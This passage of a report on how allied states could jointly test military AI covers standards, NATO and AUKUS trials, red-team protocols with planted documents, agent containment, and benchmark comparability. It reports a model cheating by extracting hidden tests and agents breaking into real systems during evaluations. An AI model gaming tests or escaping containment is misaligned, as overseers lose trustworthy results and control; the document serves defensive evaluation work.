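Vocabulary is the easiest thing for allies to standardize, because agreeing on it reveals no secrets and commits nobody to buying anything. They could adopt NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which covers evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection. For testing, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a general standard built on four terms. Evaluation, the broadest, means determining how far something meets a documented set of criteria. Testing is evaluation by measurement, using a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification is evaluation against the specification the builders worked from, and validation is evaluation against the needs of a particular use.

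The difference between verification and validation limits what mutual recognition can achieve. State A can verify once that its model finds 90% of vehicles over summer farmland, and every ally can use the result. But according to NIST, validation requires knowledge of the user, the context and the user's requirements. State A does not know how State B's artillery staff work or how much error they can tolerate, so it cannot validate the model for them. State B would still have to do some testing even if it trusted State A completely.

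NIST plans to submit its draft to the American committee that contributes to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. After that, it will have no more influence than any other contributor. The outline omits technical methods because NIST thinks the field is moving too fast to standardise them. An ally could therefore comply fully with the future standard and still test its systems with a weak attack.

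A common reporting format is slightly harder. In the European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper, the TAID Working Group lists 45 properties of trustworthy military AI and suggests metrics for them in an annex. A ministry could use the list as the headings of a report, but it would not be obvious where to put the tests with patterned panels, since at least three properties could apply. "Robustness" means maintaining performance "under any circumstances", "AI self-protection" covers reverse engineering and misuse, and the definition of "autonomy" includes coping with intentional challenges. One ministry might report the panel tests under one heading while another looks for them under a different one, so a shared format needs a separate line for each kind of attack.

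The US defence department's JATIC programme (Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability) already publishes open-source software for testing image models, which allies can share. One of its tools simulates natural changes such as blur and haze. Another, HEART, builds on the attack library ART. ART's default settings badly weakened one attack in AttackBench, so the allies would have to agree on the settings and the query budget as well as the software.

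A common tool also gives its owner influence. After the allies pledged at their 2026 summit in Ankara to make their AI models interoperable, the European Council on Foreign Relations warned that whoever defines the common standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces. Open-source tools reduce this influence because other states can read and change the code, though every change a state makes leaves its scores less comparable with the owner's.

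Several civil documents help a test centre choose a method. In 2024 the European standards body ETSI published TR 104 066, a technical report on AI security testing. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods, and its second explains how to use formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. None of these documents sets a pass mark. According to NIST's outline, formal verification of large models is not generally achievable.

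The TAID Working Group found in 2025 that many standards for trustworthy AI were unfinished and that most were written for all industries. Most of the work also covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. That describes A's vehicle recogniser well enough, but not B's agent. The group also found that the standards lacked a way to approve frequent updates. In its example, an enemy covers its anti-aircraft batteries with vegetation overnight, and engineers must retrain the model and get it approved before the next mission. The EU's AI Act, which is driving much of the European work on standards, does not apply to military systems.

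Threat models are harder to share than methods because they show what a state believes about its enemy and its own security. If a state asks for tests against an attacker who already has the model, readers may conclude that it has lost a drone. Allies also face different enemies. They could avoid both problems by agreeing on a short list of threat models, ranging from an attacker who has only paint to one who has stolen the model, and testing every system against the whole list, so that no state has to explain a particular choice.

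Secrecy is the obstacle to sharing test data. An ally's images show how sharp its cameras are, where its drones have flown and which enemy vehicles they have photographed. A single leaked copy can also spoil a test set, because a developer could train on it or an enemy could study it. Armed forces cannot easily replace a spoiled set because they have few images of the vehicles that matter most.

Choosing a metric means deciding which errors count. A detector draws a box around each vehicle. Testers usually divide the area this box shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover, and count the vehicle as found if the ratio exceeds a set limit. Suppose the true box is 20 by 8 pixels, and the model's box is the same size but shifted five pixels lengthwise. The boxes share 120 pixels and together cover 200, so the ratio is 0.6. The vehicle counts as found if the limit is 0.5 and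 as missed if it is 0.75. If the vehicle is six metres long, the error is only 1.5 metres, which hardly matters for artillery. The stricter limit would therefore make A's model look worse than it is for B's purpose.

Pass thresholds are the hardest to agree on, because each state must commit to how many missed launchers it would accept to avoid one civilian death. But the allies may not need a common threshold. If one state reports how many vehicles its model found and missed under each threat model, another can apply its own threshold to those results.

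### NATO's plans and what it has published

NATO has so far produced more plans for AI testing than published procedures. In May 2026 Maj. Gen. Lynch called the alliance "quite good at governance", according to Military Times, and said the question was whether it would apply the same rigour to AI before or after the technology outpaces the rules.

In its first AI strategy, in 2021, NATO promised to test the safety, security and robustness of AI throughout its life, including through existing NATO or national certification procedures. In February 2023 a board of lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts began to write a certification standard for AI, which NATO (2023) expected to complete by the end of that year. NATO meant the standard to turn its principles of responsible use into concrete checks, notably of governability, traceability and reliability, but did not mention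 resistance to attack in the announcement.

NATO does not appear to have published this standard by late 2026. It does not make all of its standards public, so a restricted version may exist, and it is unclear whether any NATO standard on AI testing is in force. According to its revised AI strategy of 2024, NATO still had to develop a baseline of best practices for testing and certifying AI, and to find out how mature the available test services were. The strategy's section on adversarial interference deals with international norms, disinformation and foresight, and does not propose a test.

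In its 2024 strategy, NATO also aims for an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, using the test centres of DIANA, its accelerator for defence technology. NATO describes these centres as laboratories, testbeds and field sites for innovators in DIANA's programmes, so an allied defence ministry could not necessarily send a drone to one. The European Defence Agency has a separate network of more than 300 military test centres, but the TAID Working Group says someone must first identify which of them can test AI. Allies have no published common procedure for attacking an AI model at any of these sites.

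Under NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), allies aim to bring new products into service within 24 months of identifying a need, and to finish testing and integration within 12 months of finding a possible solution. They also agreed to speed up the recognition of each other's certification standards, but only voluntarily. NATO's summary of the plan mentions "standards of approval that build trust". These seem to be its innovation badges, which go to products that have been tested successfully at allied centres, ranges or exercises.

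A NATO innovation badge carries less legal weight than a certificate. UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* (2026) describes the badge as a trusted party's assurance that a product performs as described. The scheme starts with counter-drone systems, which testers rate from one to ten in each use case, such as protecting a convoy or a border. NATO has written nine use cases and is adapting a civil European standard to test them, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace*. When one range tests a product, observers from other ranges take part, so that a badge means the same in Latvia as in Italy. Each badge applies to one configuration, so a company that changes its product significantly must have it retested, although NATO and its members were still negotiating what counts as significant.

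Allies could use much of this scheme for A's vehicle model, especially the observers and the separate ratings for each use. But the published descriptions do not require anyone to attack a product's AI, and a single rating can hide a weakness, just as average accuracy can. If a counter-drone system detects 95% of ordinary drones but only 40% of those disguised as birds, and one test drone in ten is disguised, its average detection rate is still 89.5%.

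The Brussels Times' *NATO starts first testing campaign of drone interception technologies* (2026) lists five pilot ranges, for drones and counter-drone systems, cyber, connectivity, underwater environments and shallow waters. The UK Defence Journal counts six because Finland and Sweden share one. None of them specialises in AI, although the Atlantic Council's *Innovation ranges* mentions AI-enabled decision support among the subjects of a December 2025 event in Finland.

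NATO planned to award its first badges in September 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. In November it opened a marketplace where allies can buy counter-drone systems without a further tender. Anews' *NATO launches counter-drone marketplace to speed up access to defense technologies* (2026) reports that NATO selected 16 systems from five companies and assessed them on experience from exercises and innovation activities. The systems were already in use in allied countries and Ukraine. NATO also set aside €3.1 million, or about €194,000 per system, for further testing by members and its own commands, while allies have committed more than $40 billion to counter-drone capabilities over five years. Experience in Ukraine is valuable evidence, but an ally could not use it to compare two systems that faced different drones in different months.

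NATO has a way to make a common test binding. Under its digital strategy of January 2026, NATO only advises member states to follow its interoperability rules, but the rules become mandatory when a state joins a federated network for a NATO-led operation. Members could treat AI the same way, allowing a member's model to send tracks into such a network only if it has a current test report. The strategy's principles promote the wide use of AI but don't name a test for it.

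### The AUKUS trials

Australia, Britain and the United States have gone further than NATO in one respect, by attacking each other's robots in a trial. The trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE), took place in South Australia in late 2023 under Pillar 2 of AUKUS, the part of their partnership that covers advanced technology.

According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024), British and American ground vehicles stood in for autonomous launchers and other uncrewed vehicles. They were unarmed, but their tasks included long-range precision fire missions. Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare and lasers, and through their position, navigation and timing systems, which include GPS. The testers wanted to know whether the vehicles could complete their missions and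 stay connected to the network. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* adds that the vehicles ran many missions, including route reconnaissance.

This division of labour is a good model for A and B. A team from another country has less reason to test a vehicle leniently than the people who built it do, and the owners learn what an outsider would try first. But the two governments' accounts contain very little that a fourth country could use.

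| What an ally would need to know | What the two accounts contain |
|---|---|
| Vehicles | British and American ground vehicles, without model names or software versions |
| Missions | Reconnaissance and precision fire; "a large number" |
| Attacks | Electronic warfare, lasers and navigation attacks, without power, distance or duration |
| What the attackers knew | Nothing |
| Missions completed with and without attack | Nothing |
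| Weaknesses found and repaired | Nothing |

The partners have good reason to keep some of this secret, since an enemy could use a table of results to choose a jammer. But without any figures, outsiders cannot check the British account's claim that the outcomes will improve the resilience of AUKUS systems.

The two accounts also describe mainly attacks on sensors and signals, and neither mentions patterned panels, poisoned training data or other attacks on the AI models themselves. A vehicle that keeps driving when its GPS fails may still mistake a painted board for an open road. Kimberly Sablon, a US defence official, spoke of "rigorous red teaming of our autonomous and AI systems" but did not say what the red team had tried.

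A later trial raised a different problem, that of models changing soon after they are tested. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, published in August 2024, describes drones from all three countries that flew in the same airspace and helped a human operator to locate and destroy targets on the ground. During the trial, a joint team retrained the AI and put the new versions on the drones. The government reports that the systems shortened the time needed to identify targets, but gives no figures and mentions no attack on the drones. If A's engineers worked like this, B might receive a test report on a model that A replaced the same day, so every track would need to carry the model's version number.

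AUKUS has since launched its first official signature project under Pillar 2, which will develop equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with the first deliveries in 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Partners Advance Submarine Program, Launch First Pillar II Signature Project*. Each country will begin with equipment that fits the others' vehicles. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, concluded in December that Pillar 2 had established important mechanisms for cooperation and experimentation but would be judged by whether it delivers (*Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, 2026). For AI testing, delivery would mean a procedure that the three countries could repeat, and at least a shared set of results.

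### Principles that even rivals accept

States agree much more easily on principles than on procedures. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a white paper in which American, Indian, European and Chinese experts agreed on 22 practices for testing military AI after nearly two years of unofficial talks.

Many of these practices would improve A's report. Testers should gather data in conditions as close as possible to those of the mission and keep testing throughout a system's life. They should state how they validated their simulations, especially for systems that an enemy will try to deceive. A force should identify and deal with any new hazards before it uses a system in a new setting. Test plans should also explain how the results will reach everyone who needs them. Governments should publish parts of their test processes, consider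 standards for investigating serious incidents, and be cautious until they have more experience.

The experts also wanted specific tests of attacks on data and models, in addition to independent red teams. But this appears in the paper's discussion of what makes AI different, and none of the 22 practices in CNAS's summary specifies an attack, a budget or a metric. That vagueness probably made agreement possible, since American and Chinese experts can both endorse realistic testing without revealing which disguises defeat their models. Allies can be more specific because they have less to fear from each other.

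### When a benchmark score misleads

A benchmark is reliable if repeated runs give about the same score, and valid if the score measures what its users want to know. A test that covers only farmland in summer can be reliable without being valid for B's towns in winter.

A and B could check the benchmark's validity by ranking four models on it, then flying all four past the same disguised trucks to see if the ranking holds in the field. An exact match would be fairly good evidence of validity, because it would happen by chance only once in 24 times. The rankings may not match, since Woo and Lee's best patch placement on the computer was not the best outdoors. A benchmark also has to be difficult enough to separate the models, because it doesn't help in choosing between them if they all score 99%.

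A benchmark can stop being valid if its items leak. Suppose A's developers have trained, perhaps without knowing it, on a fifth of the test images. The model gets all of these right and 70% of the rest, so it scores 76% and beats a rival that scores 74% without having seen any of the images. A can look for a leak by photographing more vehicles under the same conditions. If the model gets 76% of 600 old images right and 70% of 600 new ones, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. With 100 images of each kind, the same gap could easily be due to chance. Even a real gap does not prove a leak, because the new images may be harder.

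Benchmarks can also contain faulty items. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that had become a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The two faults make each other worse, because a model may fail a flawed task despite solving it correctly, and pass by reproducing the expected solution from its training data. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

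Labels on military images are prone to similar mistakes. Analysts labeling a photograph of a vehicle under a net may misidentify it for the same reason the model does. Testers should instead record what each vehicle is when they park it. They should also review the items that good models fail, as OpenAI did, and a sample of the items they pass, because a wrong label can make a wrong answer look right.

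Developers can also train to the test without seeing its hidden items. If the allies publish twelve panel patterns, A's engineers can train the model to resist those twelve and leave it vulnerable to a thirteenth. Repeated submissions can also inflate the reported score. Suppose A submits 20 versions of its model to a hidden set of 400 images, and all of them have a true accuracy of 75%. If their scores vary independently, the best of them will typically score about 79% by chance, and A would report a four-point improvement that did not occur. Limiting the number of submissions prevents most of this inflation.

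### A joint protocol for A's drone

States A and B could combine these elements as follows. The quantities are only examples, and the states would have to negotiate separately who runs the tests and who may read the full results.

1. B describes how it will use the tracks, for example to plan artillery fire against launchers near towns in winter. It also writes down the results it would need and seals them, so that it cannot adjust its pass mark after it has seen the scores.
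2. A freezes the system and records a checksum for every part. The TAID Working Group treats a model and the processing immediately before and after it as one unit, because testers cannot verify them separately. The frozen system therefore includes the camera software, the detection threshold and the tracking software.
3. The two states choose their threat models. The table below suggests three. For each one, the red team tries both to hide a launcher and to make a civilian lorry look like one.
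4. Both states contribute images from their own terrain and seasons, and each checks a sample of the other's labels. They release half of the images for practice and seal the rest. Every year they replace a quarter of the sealed images, and use the other three quarters to compare new scores with old ones.
5. The testers check their tools. An attack with no limit on the size of the change must succeed every time, and the red team must be able to defeat an undefended model that both states know. If either check fails, they repair the tools before they test A's model.
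6. A submits one version to the sealed set. The testers run it on ordinary images, then on images with fog, blur and sensor noise, then under a standard attack such as AutoAttack, adapted for detectors. Finally, the red team designs attacks for this particular model.
7. The red team takes its best disguises to a test range, with observers from B. Flights with and without disguises alternate, and some trucks carry plain panels of the same size for comparison.
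8. A reports the number of vehicles found and missed under each threat model, including every failed attack.
9. B opens its sealed requirements and runs whatever extra tests its own use demands. It then accepts the tracks for particular purposes until a fixed date.

| Enemy | What the red team receives | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Has paint, nets and mud | Nothing about the model | Two days |
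| Has bought a similar model | A public vehicle detector | Two weeks |
| Has captured a drone | A's model, software and defences | Six weeks |

Suppose the model finds 188 of 200 vehicles without disguise, and 170, 150 and 96 of 200 against these three enemies. B had required at least 65% against an enemy with a similar model. The model finds 75%, and allowing for chance, the true rate is probably above 68%. But against an enemy who has captured a drone, it finds only 48%. B could reasonably accept the tracks on condition that A tells it at once if a drone comes down on the enemy's side of the border.

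### Testing an agent without letting it out

The test of B's staff agent can follow most of the same steps, with planted documents in place of panels and a list of forbidden actions in place of wrong labels. The testers should report how often attacks succeed after one, ten and a hundred attempts, and how much of its normal work the agent completes. If A uses the same agent, each state should also run it on its own computers. Eurasia Review's op-ed describes two identical systems that must wait for a check before they release a track. One computer is overloaded, reaches its time limit and follows its fallback procedure instead. The op-ed recommends replaying the same inputs on each ally's machines under controlled stress, to see whether the safety limits and permissions still hold.

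An agent can also do real damage during a test, unlike an image classifier on a test computer. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. Containment needs to be particularly strong when the red team is trying to make B's agent misbehave.

The agent should run on separate computers with no connection to the internet or the command network. If it needs web pages, the testers can give it recorded copies. Its tools should be replicas, so a request for a drone flight returns old video and a change to the target list affects only a copy. It should have no real passwords. The testers can leave fake ones where the agent might find them, and treat any attempt to use one as an alarm.

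The monitoring software, the off switch and the scoring program should be on machines the agent cannot reach. Otherwise it could alter the record of its own behaviour or search for the answers. The testers should also limit the agent's running time, its computing power and the number of copies running at once, and prevent the copies from exchanging messages unless the test is about cooperation. Before the agent starts, human specialists should spend a few days trying to break out of the environment, including through minor services that administrators tend to forget, such as the one that looks up internet addresses.

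Both states must have written rules that allow someone on duty to stop the test without asking permission. If the agent escapes the test environment or tries to, the testers should count this as a result and report it to the ally, even if they then repair the environment and repeat the run. Afterwards they should keep the logs, erase the agent's memory and replace any computer that it may have altered.

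Containment makes the test less realistic. An agent may behave differently with real tools than with replicas, and NIST warns that a system that works well in one evaluation may not work well where people and organisations interact with it differently. B could narrow this gap by adding a final stage in which the agent reads real messages alongside the staff but has no tools or outside connection. Officers would compare the agent's summaries with their own but would not act on the agent's. Planted documents would need a marker visible only to the testers, so that nobody mistakes them for intelligence.

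### Keeping the protocol fast enough

The drone protocol takes 14 weeks if preparation takes four, the red team's work six, the flights two and the report two. This fits within the 12 months that NATO allows for testing and integration, but not within the Pentagon's 30 days for adopting new models. A could release the results in stages, starting with those for the ordinary images and the standard attack in the first two weeks of testing. B could use the tracks only for drone planning until the rest arrive.

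In the TAID Working Group's example of the camouflaged batteries, A's engineers have only one night, which is too short for any version of this protocol. They could agree with B in advance on which kinds of update A may make overnight, such as retraining on new images without changing the model's structure. A would test the new version on the practice images and the stored attacks before the morning's flights, and mark that version's tracks as provisional until a red team has attacked it directly.

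## Why evaluations by different organisations are hard to compare

Suppose the laboratories of two allies, A and B, both run adversarial attacks on A's vehicle-recognition model. A's laboratory reports a robust accuracy of 62%, and B's reports 54%. The model may have changed between the two tests, B's attackers may have been more skilful, or B may have drawn harder images by chance. Until the allies know which of these explains the difference, B cannot tell how far to trust the next report from A's laboratory.

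### Repeatability, reproducibility and comparability

Under ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, a test is repeatable if one laboratory gets nearly the same result when it repeats the test on the same system within a short period, with the same staff and equipment. It is reproducible if different laboratories get nearly the same result when they apply the same method to the same system with their own staff and equipment. Machine-learning researchers often call a result reproducible if somebody can rerun the original code and get the same number, which is closer to repeatability.

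Two results are comparable if a difference between them reflects a difference between the systems and not between the tests. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, says that evaluators should always score outputs by the same criteria, but that how they obtain the outputs depends on their purpose. If they want to know what each model can do at its best, they may adapt the prompt to each one, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities.

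In an adaptive attack, the red team tailors its methods to the defence, so it attacks two defended models differently. Their scores can still be comparable if the team had the same knowledge, time and computing power in both cases. An identical attack may be a worse basis for comparison if it happens to fail against one model's defence.

Agreement between laboratories does not make a result correct. If two laboratories both use FGSM, a weak one-step attack, they may agree to within a tenth of a percentage point on a robust accuracy that is 30 points too high. The op-ed in Eurasia Review describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Two test centres that download the same attack library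 are probably less independent than those programmers were.

### An eight-point gap that may be chance

Suppose A's 62% comes from 200 images, of which 124 survived the attack, and B's 54% comes from 200 different images, of which 108 survived. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.54 × 0.46/200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, so it is 8 ± 10 points, or roughly −2 to +18. The results therefore do not show that the two laboratories measure differently. They do not show that the laboratories agree either, since a true gap of 15 points would also fit.

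If the true gap were 8 points, a comparison of this size would detect it only about 37% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, each laboratory would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.08² ≈ 593

or about 600 images. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real gap.

The laboratories would usually need fewer images if they shared them. Suppose both attack the same 200, with these results:

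| | Survived B's attack | Did not survive B's attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Survived A's attack** | 100 | 24 |
| **Did not survive A's attack** | 8 | 68 |

The scores are still 62% and 54%, but only the 32 images on which the laboratories disagree contribute to the uncertainty. The interval shrinks to about 8 ± 5 points, which excludes zero. Just under 200 shared images would give 80% power in this case. The reduction in sample size depends on how often the laboratories agree. If A's result on an image did not help predict B's, they would need about 600 shared images, as many as each needed before.

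Sharing also helps the allies find the cause. B's staff can examine the 24 images on which only their attack succeeded, and may discover that A's attack stopped too early. Since the model withstood both attacks on only 100 images, its robust accuracy on this set is at most 50%, lower than either laboratory reported.

### Where the differences come from

If the organisations test on separate sets of images, even 600 images each would show only that a gap exists. The table lists possible causes of the gap, starting with the system itself.

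| Source of disagreement | How the two tests might differ | What would reveal or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | A retrained the model before B tested it | Checksums, and sample inputs with their expected outputs |
| Threat model | B's red team had the model's weights and A's did not | The same written description of the attacker |
| Attack strength and computing power | A's attack took 10 steps per image and B's took 100 | The same budget, and shared attack code |
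| Test data | A used farmland and B used towns | Shared images |
| Harness | One agent kept its notes between steps and the other lost them | The same software, or results from both versions |
| Scoring rule | A counted a crash as a successful defence and B left it out | Each laboratory scores the other's logs |
| Random sampling | Each laboratory ran the test once, with different random starts | Several runs, with their spread |
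| Hardware | The two computers round numbers differently | The same saved inputs on both machines |

Repeating an evaluation reduces the noise from random sampling, but it does not remove the effect of a different threat model or scoring rule, because that effect shifts every run in the same direction.

Two laboratories may test different versions of a model even when they use the same model name. NAAIMES warns that companies may serve one language model with materially different capabilities, for example because of quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Faulty software or a wrongly formatted prompt can also degrade a model, and evaluators may not notice this in the average score. The guidance recommends a small trial run, and an investigation if the results differ substantially from published ones. A's vehicle model has no published scores, so A would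 have to send B a set of images with the exact outputs it obtained.

The attack software matters too, since Cinà and colleagues found that different libraries' versions of one attack can vary greatly in strength.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model must learn by playing, without instructions. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. The organisation that runs the benchmark tested one model under two harnesses, which gives an unusually clear measurement of how much a harness can affect a score, although the benchmark does not test resistance to attack.

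Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
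|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra's headline scores were its best under each harness, 62.7% under the standard one and 99.9% under the other. These scores come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the difference is 35.9 points. A laboratory using the standard harness would also advise B to pay for maximum reasoning, while one using the other harness would find almost no benefit from it, partly because the scores there are already close to 100%.

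OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirm that such settings can have a very large effect.

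Readers then compared scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower figure came from the standard harness. TNW had published the same comparison itself. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard harness, which is still a large improvement over 7.8% but much smaller than the comparison suggested.

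ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the other measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. B might use results from the standard harness to shortlist models for its staff agent. Before fielding one, it would need results from the harness its staff will use. Those tests would also need to include attacks, because a harness that helps an agent remember its work could also help a planted instruction persist from one document to the next.

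### Three results from one set of runs

The scoring rule alone can change a result more than twentyfold. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others its intermediate submissions contained code to expose the hidden tests.

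| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A second laboratory that applied METR's standard rule could therefore still get a different result if it worded the tasks differently.

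B's agent poses a similar problem. Suppose A's testers give it 100 planted documents. Ten cause a forbidden action, 60 do not, and 30 crash the agent. The attack success rate is 10% if the testers count crashes as resistance, 14% if they exclude them, and 40% if they count them as successful attacks. A crash is enough for an enemy who wants to stop B's morning summary, so 40% is the right figure for that threat model. A should report all three counts so that B can calculate the rate it needs.

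### Different machines, different text

A language model may respond differently to the same prompt, even with the same settings. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to an open model for information about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts. The researchers had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always chose the most likely next token.

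All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". From there the texts diverged further, and the most common version appeared only 78 times.

Rounding can make the same language model give different answers to the same prompt. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

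To make the texts match, the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order in which they were done. In a separate speed test, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. The fix does not guarantee the same text on a different graphics processor or software version, so A and B could each have a repeatable agent and still get different summaries.

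Most such differences are harmless. An agent may choose different words or a different but acceptable reconnaissance route, as long as its safety limits still hold. Eurasia Review's op-ed suggests that testers first change one condition at a time, such as load, power or tool response time, to find the cause of a difference. They would then change several together to imitate real operation.

Rounding should matter less for A's vehicle model, since it can change the label only when two labels have almost equal scores. But an attack pushes images towards such near-ties, so some altered images that barely fooled the model on A's computer may not fool it on B's. The testers should save the altered images and report how many still fool the model on other computers.

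### The safety institutes' joint tests

Governments have some experience of testing AI together through NAAIMES, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In February 2025 it published an exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third exercise, on agents, which had participants from every member except the United States.

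*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this third exercise, which mainly aimed to improve test methods. Singapore's institute led one part, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants collected 156 tasks in English and translated both the tasks and the simulated tools that the agents could use into eight other languages. Some tasks contained planted instructions, such as an instruction to send the user's private data to a third party.

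Two models acted as agents, and two others judged the agents' actions. Singapore ran the main tests on its own software and sent the records to the other institutes, whose staff scored them by hand in their own languages. France also tried another model and a different prompt for the judges, and South Korea varied the temperature and the size of the model.

The larger of the two agents passed between about 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller between about 14% and 35%. An agent failed if it gave in to an attack, but also if it refused a harmless task because the task contained a planted instruction. A low pass rate could therefore mean that an agent was easy to manipulate or that it was too cautious, which are different problems for B.

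The results differed for several reasons:

- **The judges disagreed with people.** One judge model gave a different verdict from the human scorers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as failure because the agent had partly complied, while some of the judges passed it.
- **People disagreed with each other.** They could not always agree whether a task was harmful, such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some scorers forced every case into pass or fail, and others were readier to mark it as impossible to assess.
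- **The translations introduced faults.** Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, and the tool then failed.
- **The samples were small.** Each model attempted each task once per language in the main tests. A pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a 95% margin of about 8 points from sampling alone.

Two allies could easily report different results for the same behaviour because their judges disagree. Suppose allies A and B score the same 500 recorded runs, 100 of which contain a forbidden action. If A's judge misses 10 of the 100 and B's misses 40, A will report an attack success rate of 18% and B will report 12%. In a joint test of data leaks, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) noted that automated and human evaluations may be inconsistent because opinions differ about a task and its context.

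The second part of the exercise came closer to a comparison between laboratories. The United Kingdom, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on two benchmarks of hacking challenges, one with 40 challenges and the other with 79. The British institute suggested common software for connecting the models. All three started from a shared baseline of 10 attempts per task, the same temperature and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then each varied different settings.

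The choice of benchmark affected success most. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit barely helped, even for a model that had often reached the limit. Higher temperatures reduced the success of one model but not the other. Seah and colleagues suggest that this was because other settings already restricted the second model's choice of words, so two laboratories can set the same temperature and still allow different amounts of randomness.

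Results from single attempts were unreliable. On the larger benchmark, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 tasks, and the other model did so on 39. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. If this holds for military agents, five runs of each scenario would be a sensible minimum for measuring an average, although an enemy may get many more than five chances.

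These exercises show which settings matter, but not how much laboratories differ when they all try to do the same thing, which is what the allies need to know. In the first part, one institute ran all the main tests, so the comparison covers only scoring. The network's 2026 guidance doesn't answer this either, because it excludes red-team tests and says that agents need further guidance. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members will next work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

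### How other fields compare their laboratories

Measurements of lead in drinking water are also hard to compare between laboratories. To deal with this, an organiser gives each laboratory an identical sample from one batch of water and compares the results. ISO 5725 describes how to use such comparisons to estimate a measurement method's precision, and ISO 13528 gives statistical methods for assessing the laboratories' performance.

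ISO 5725 treats each result as the sum of the overall average, a deviation typical of the laboratory and a random error. The variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up:

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

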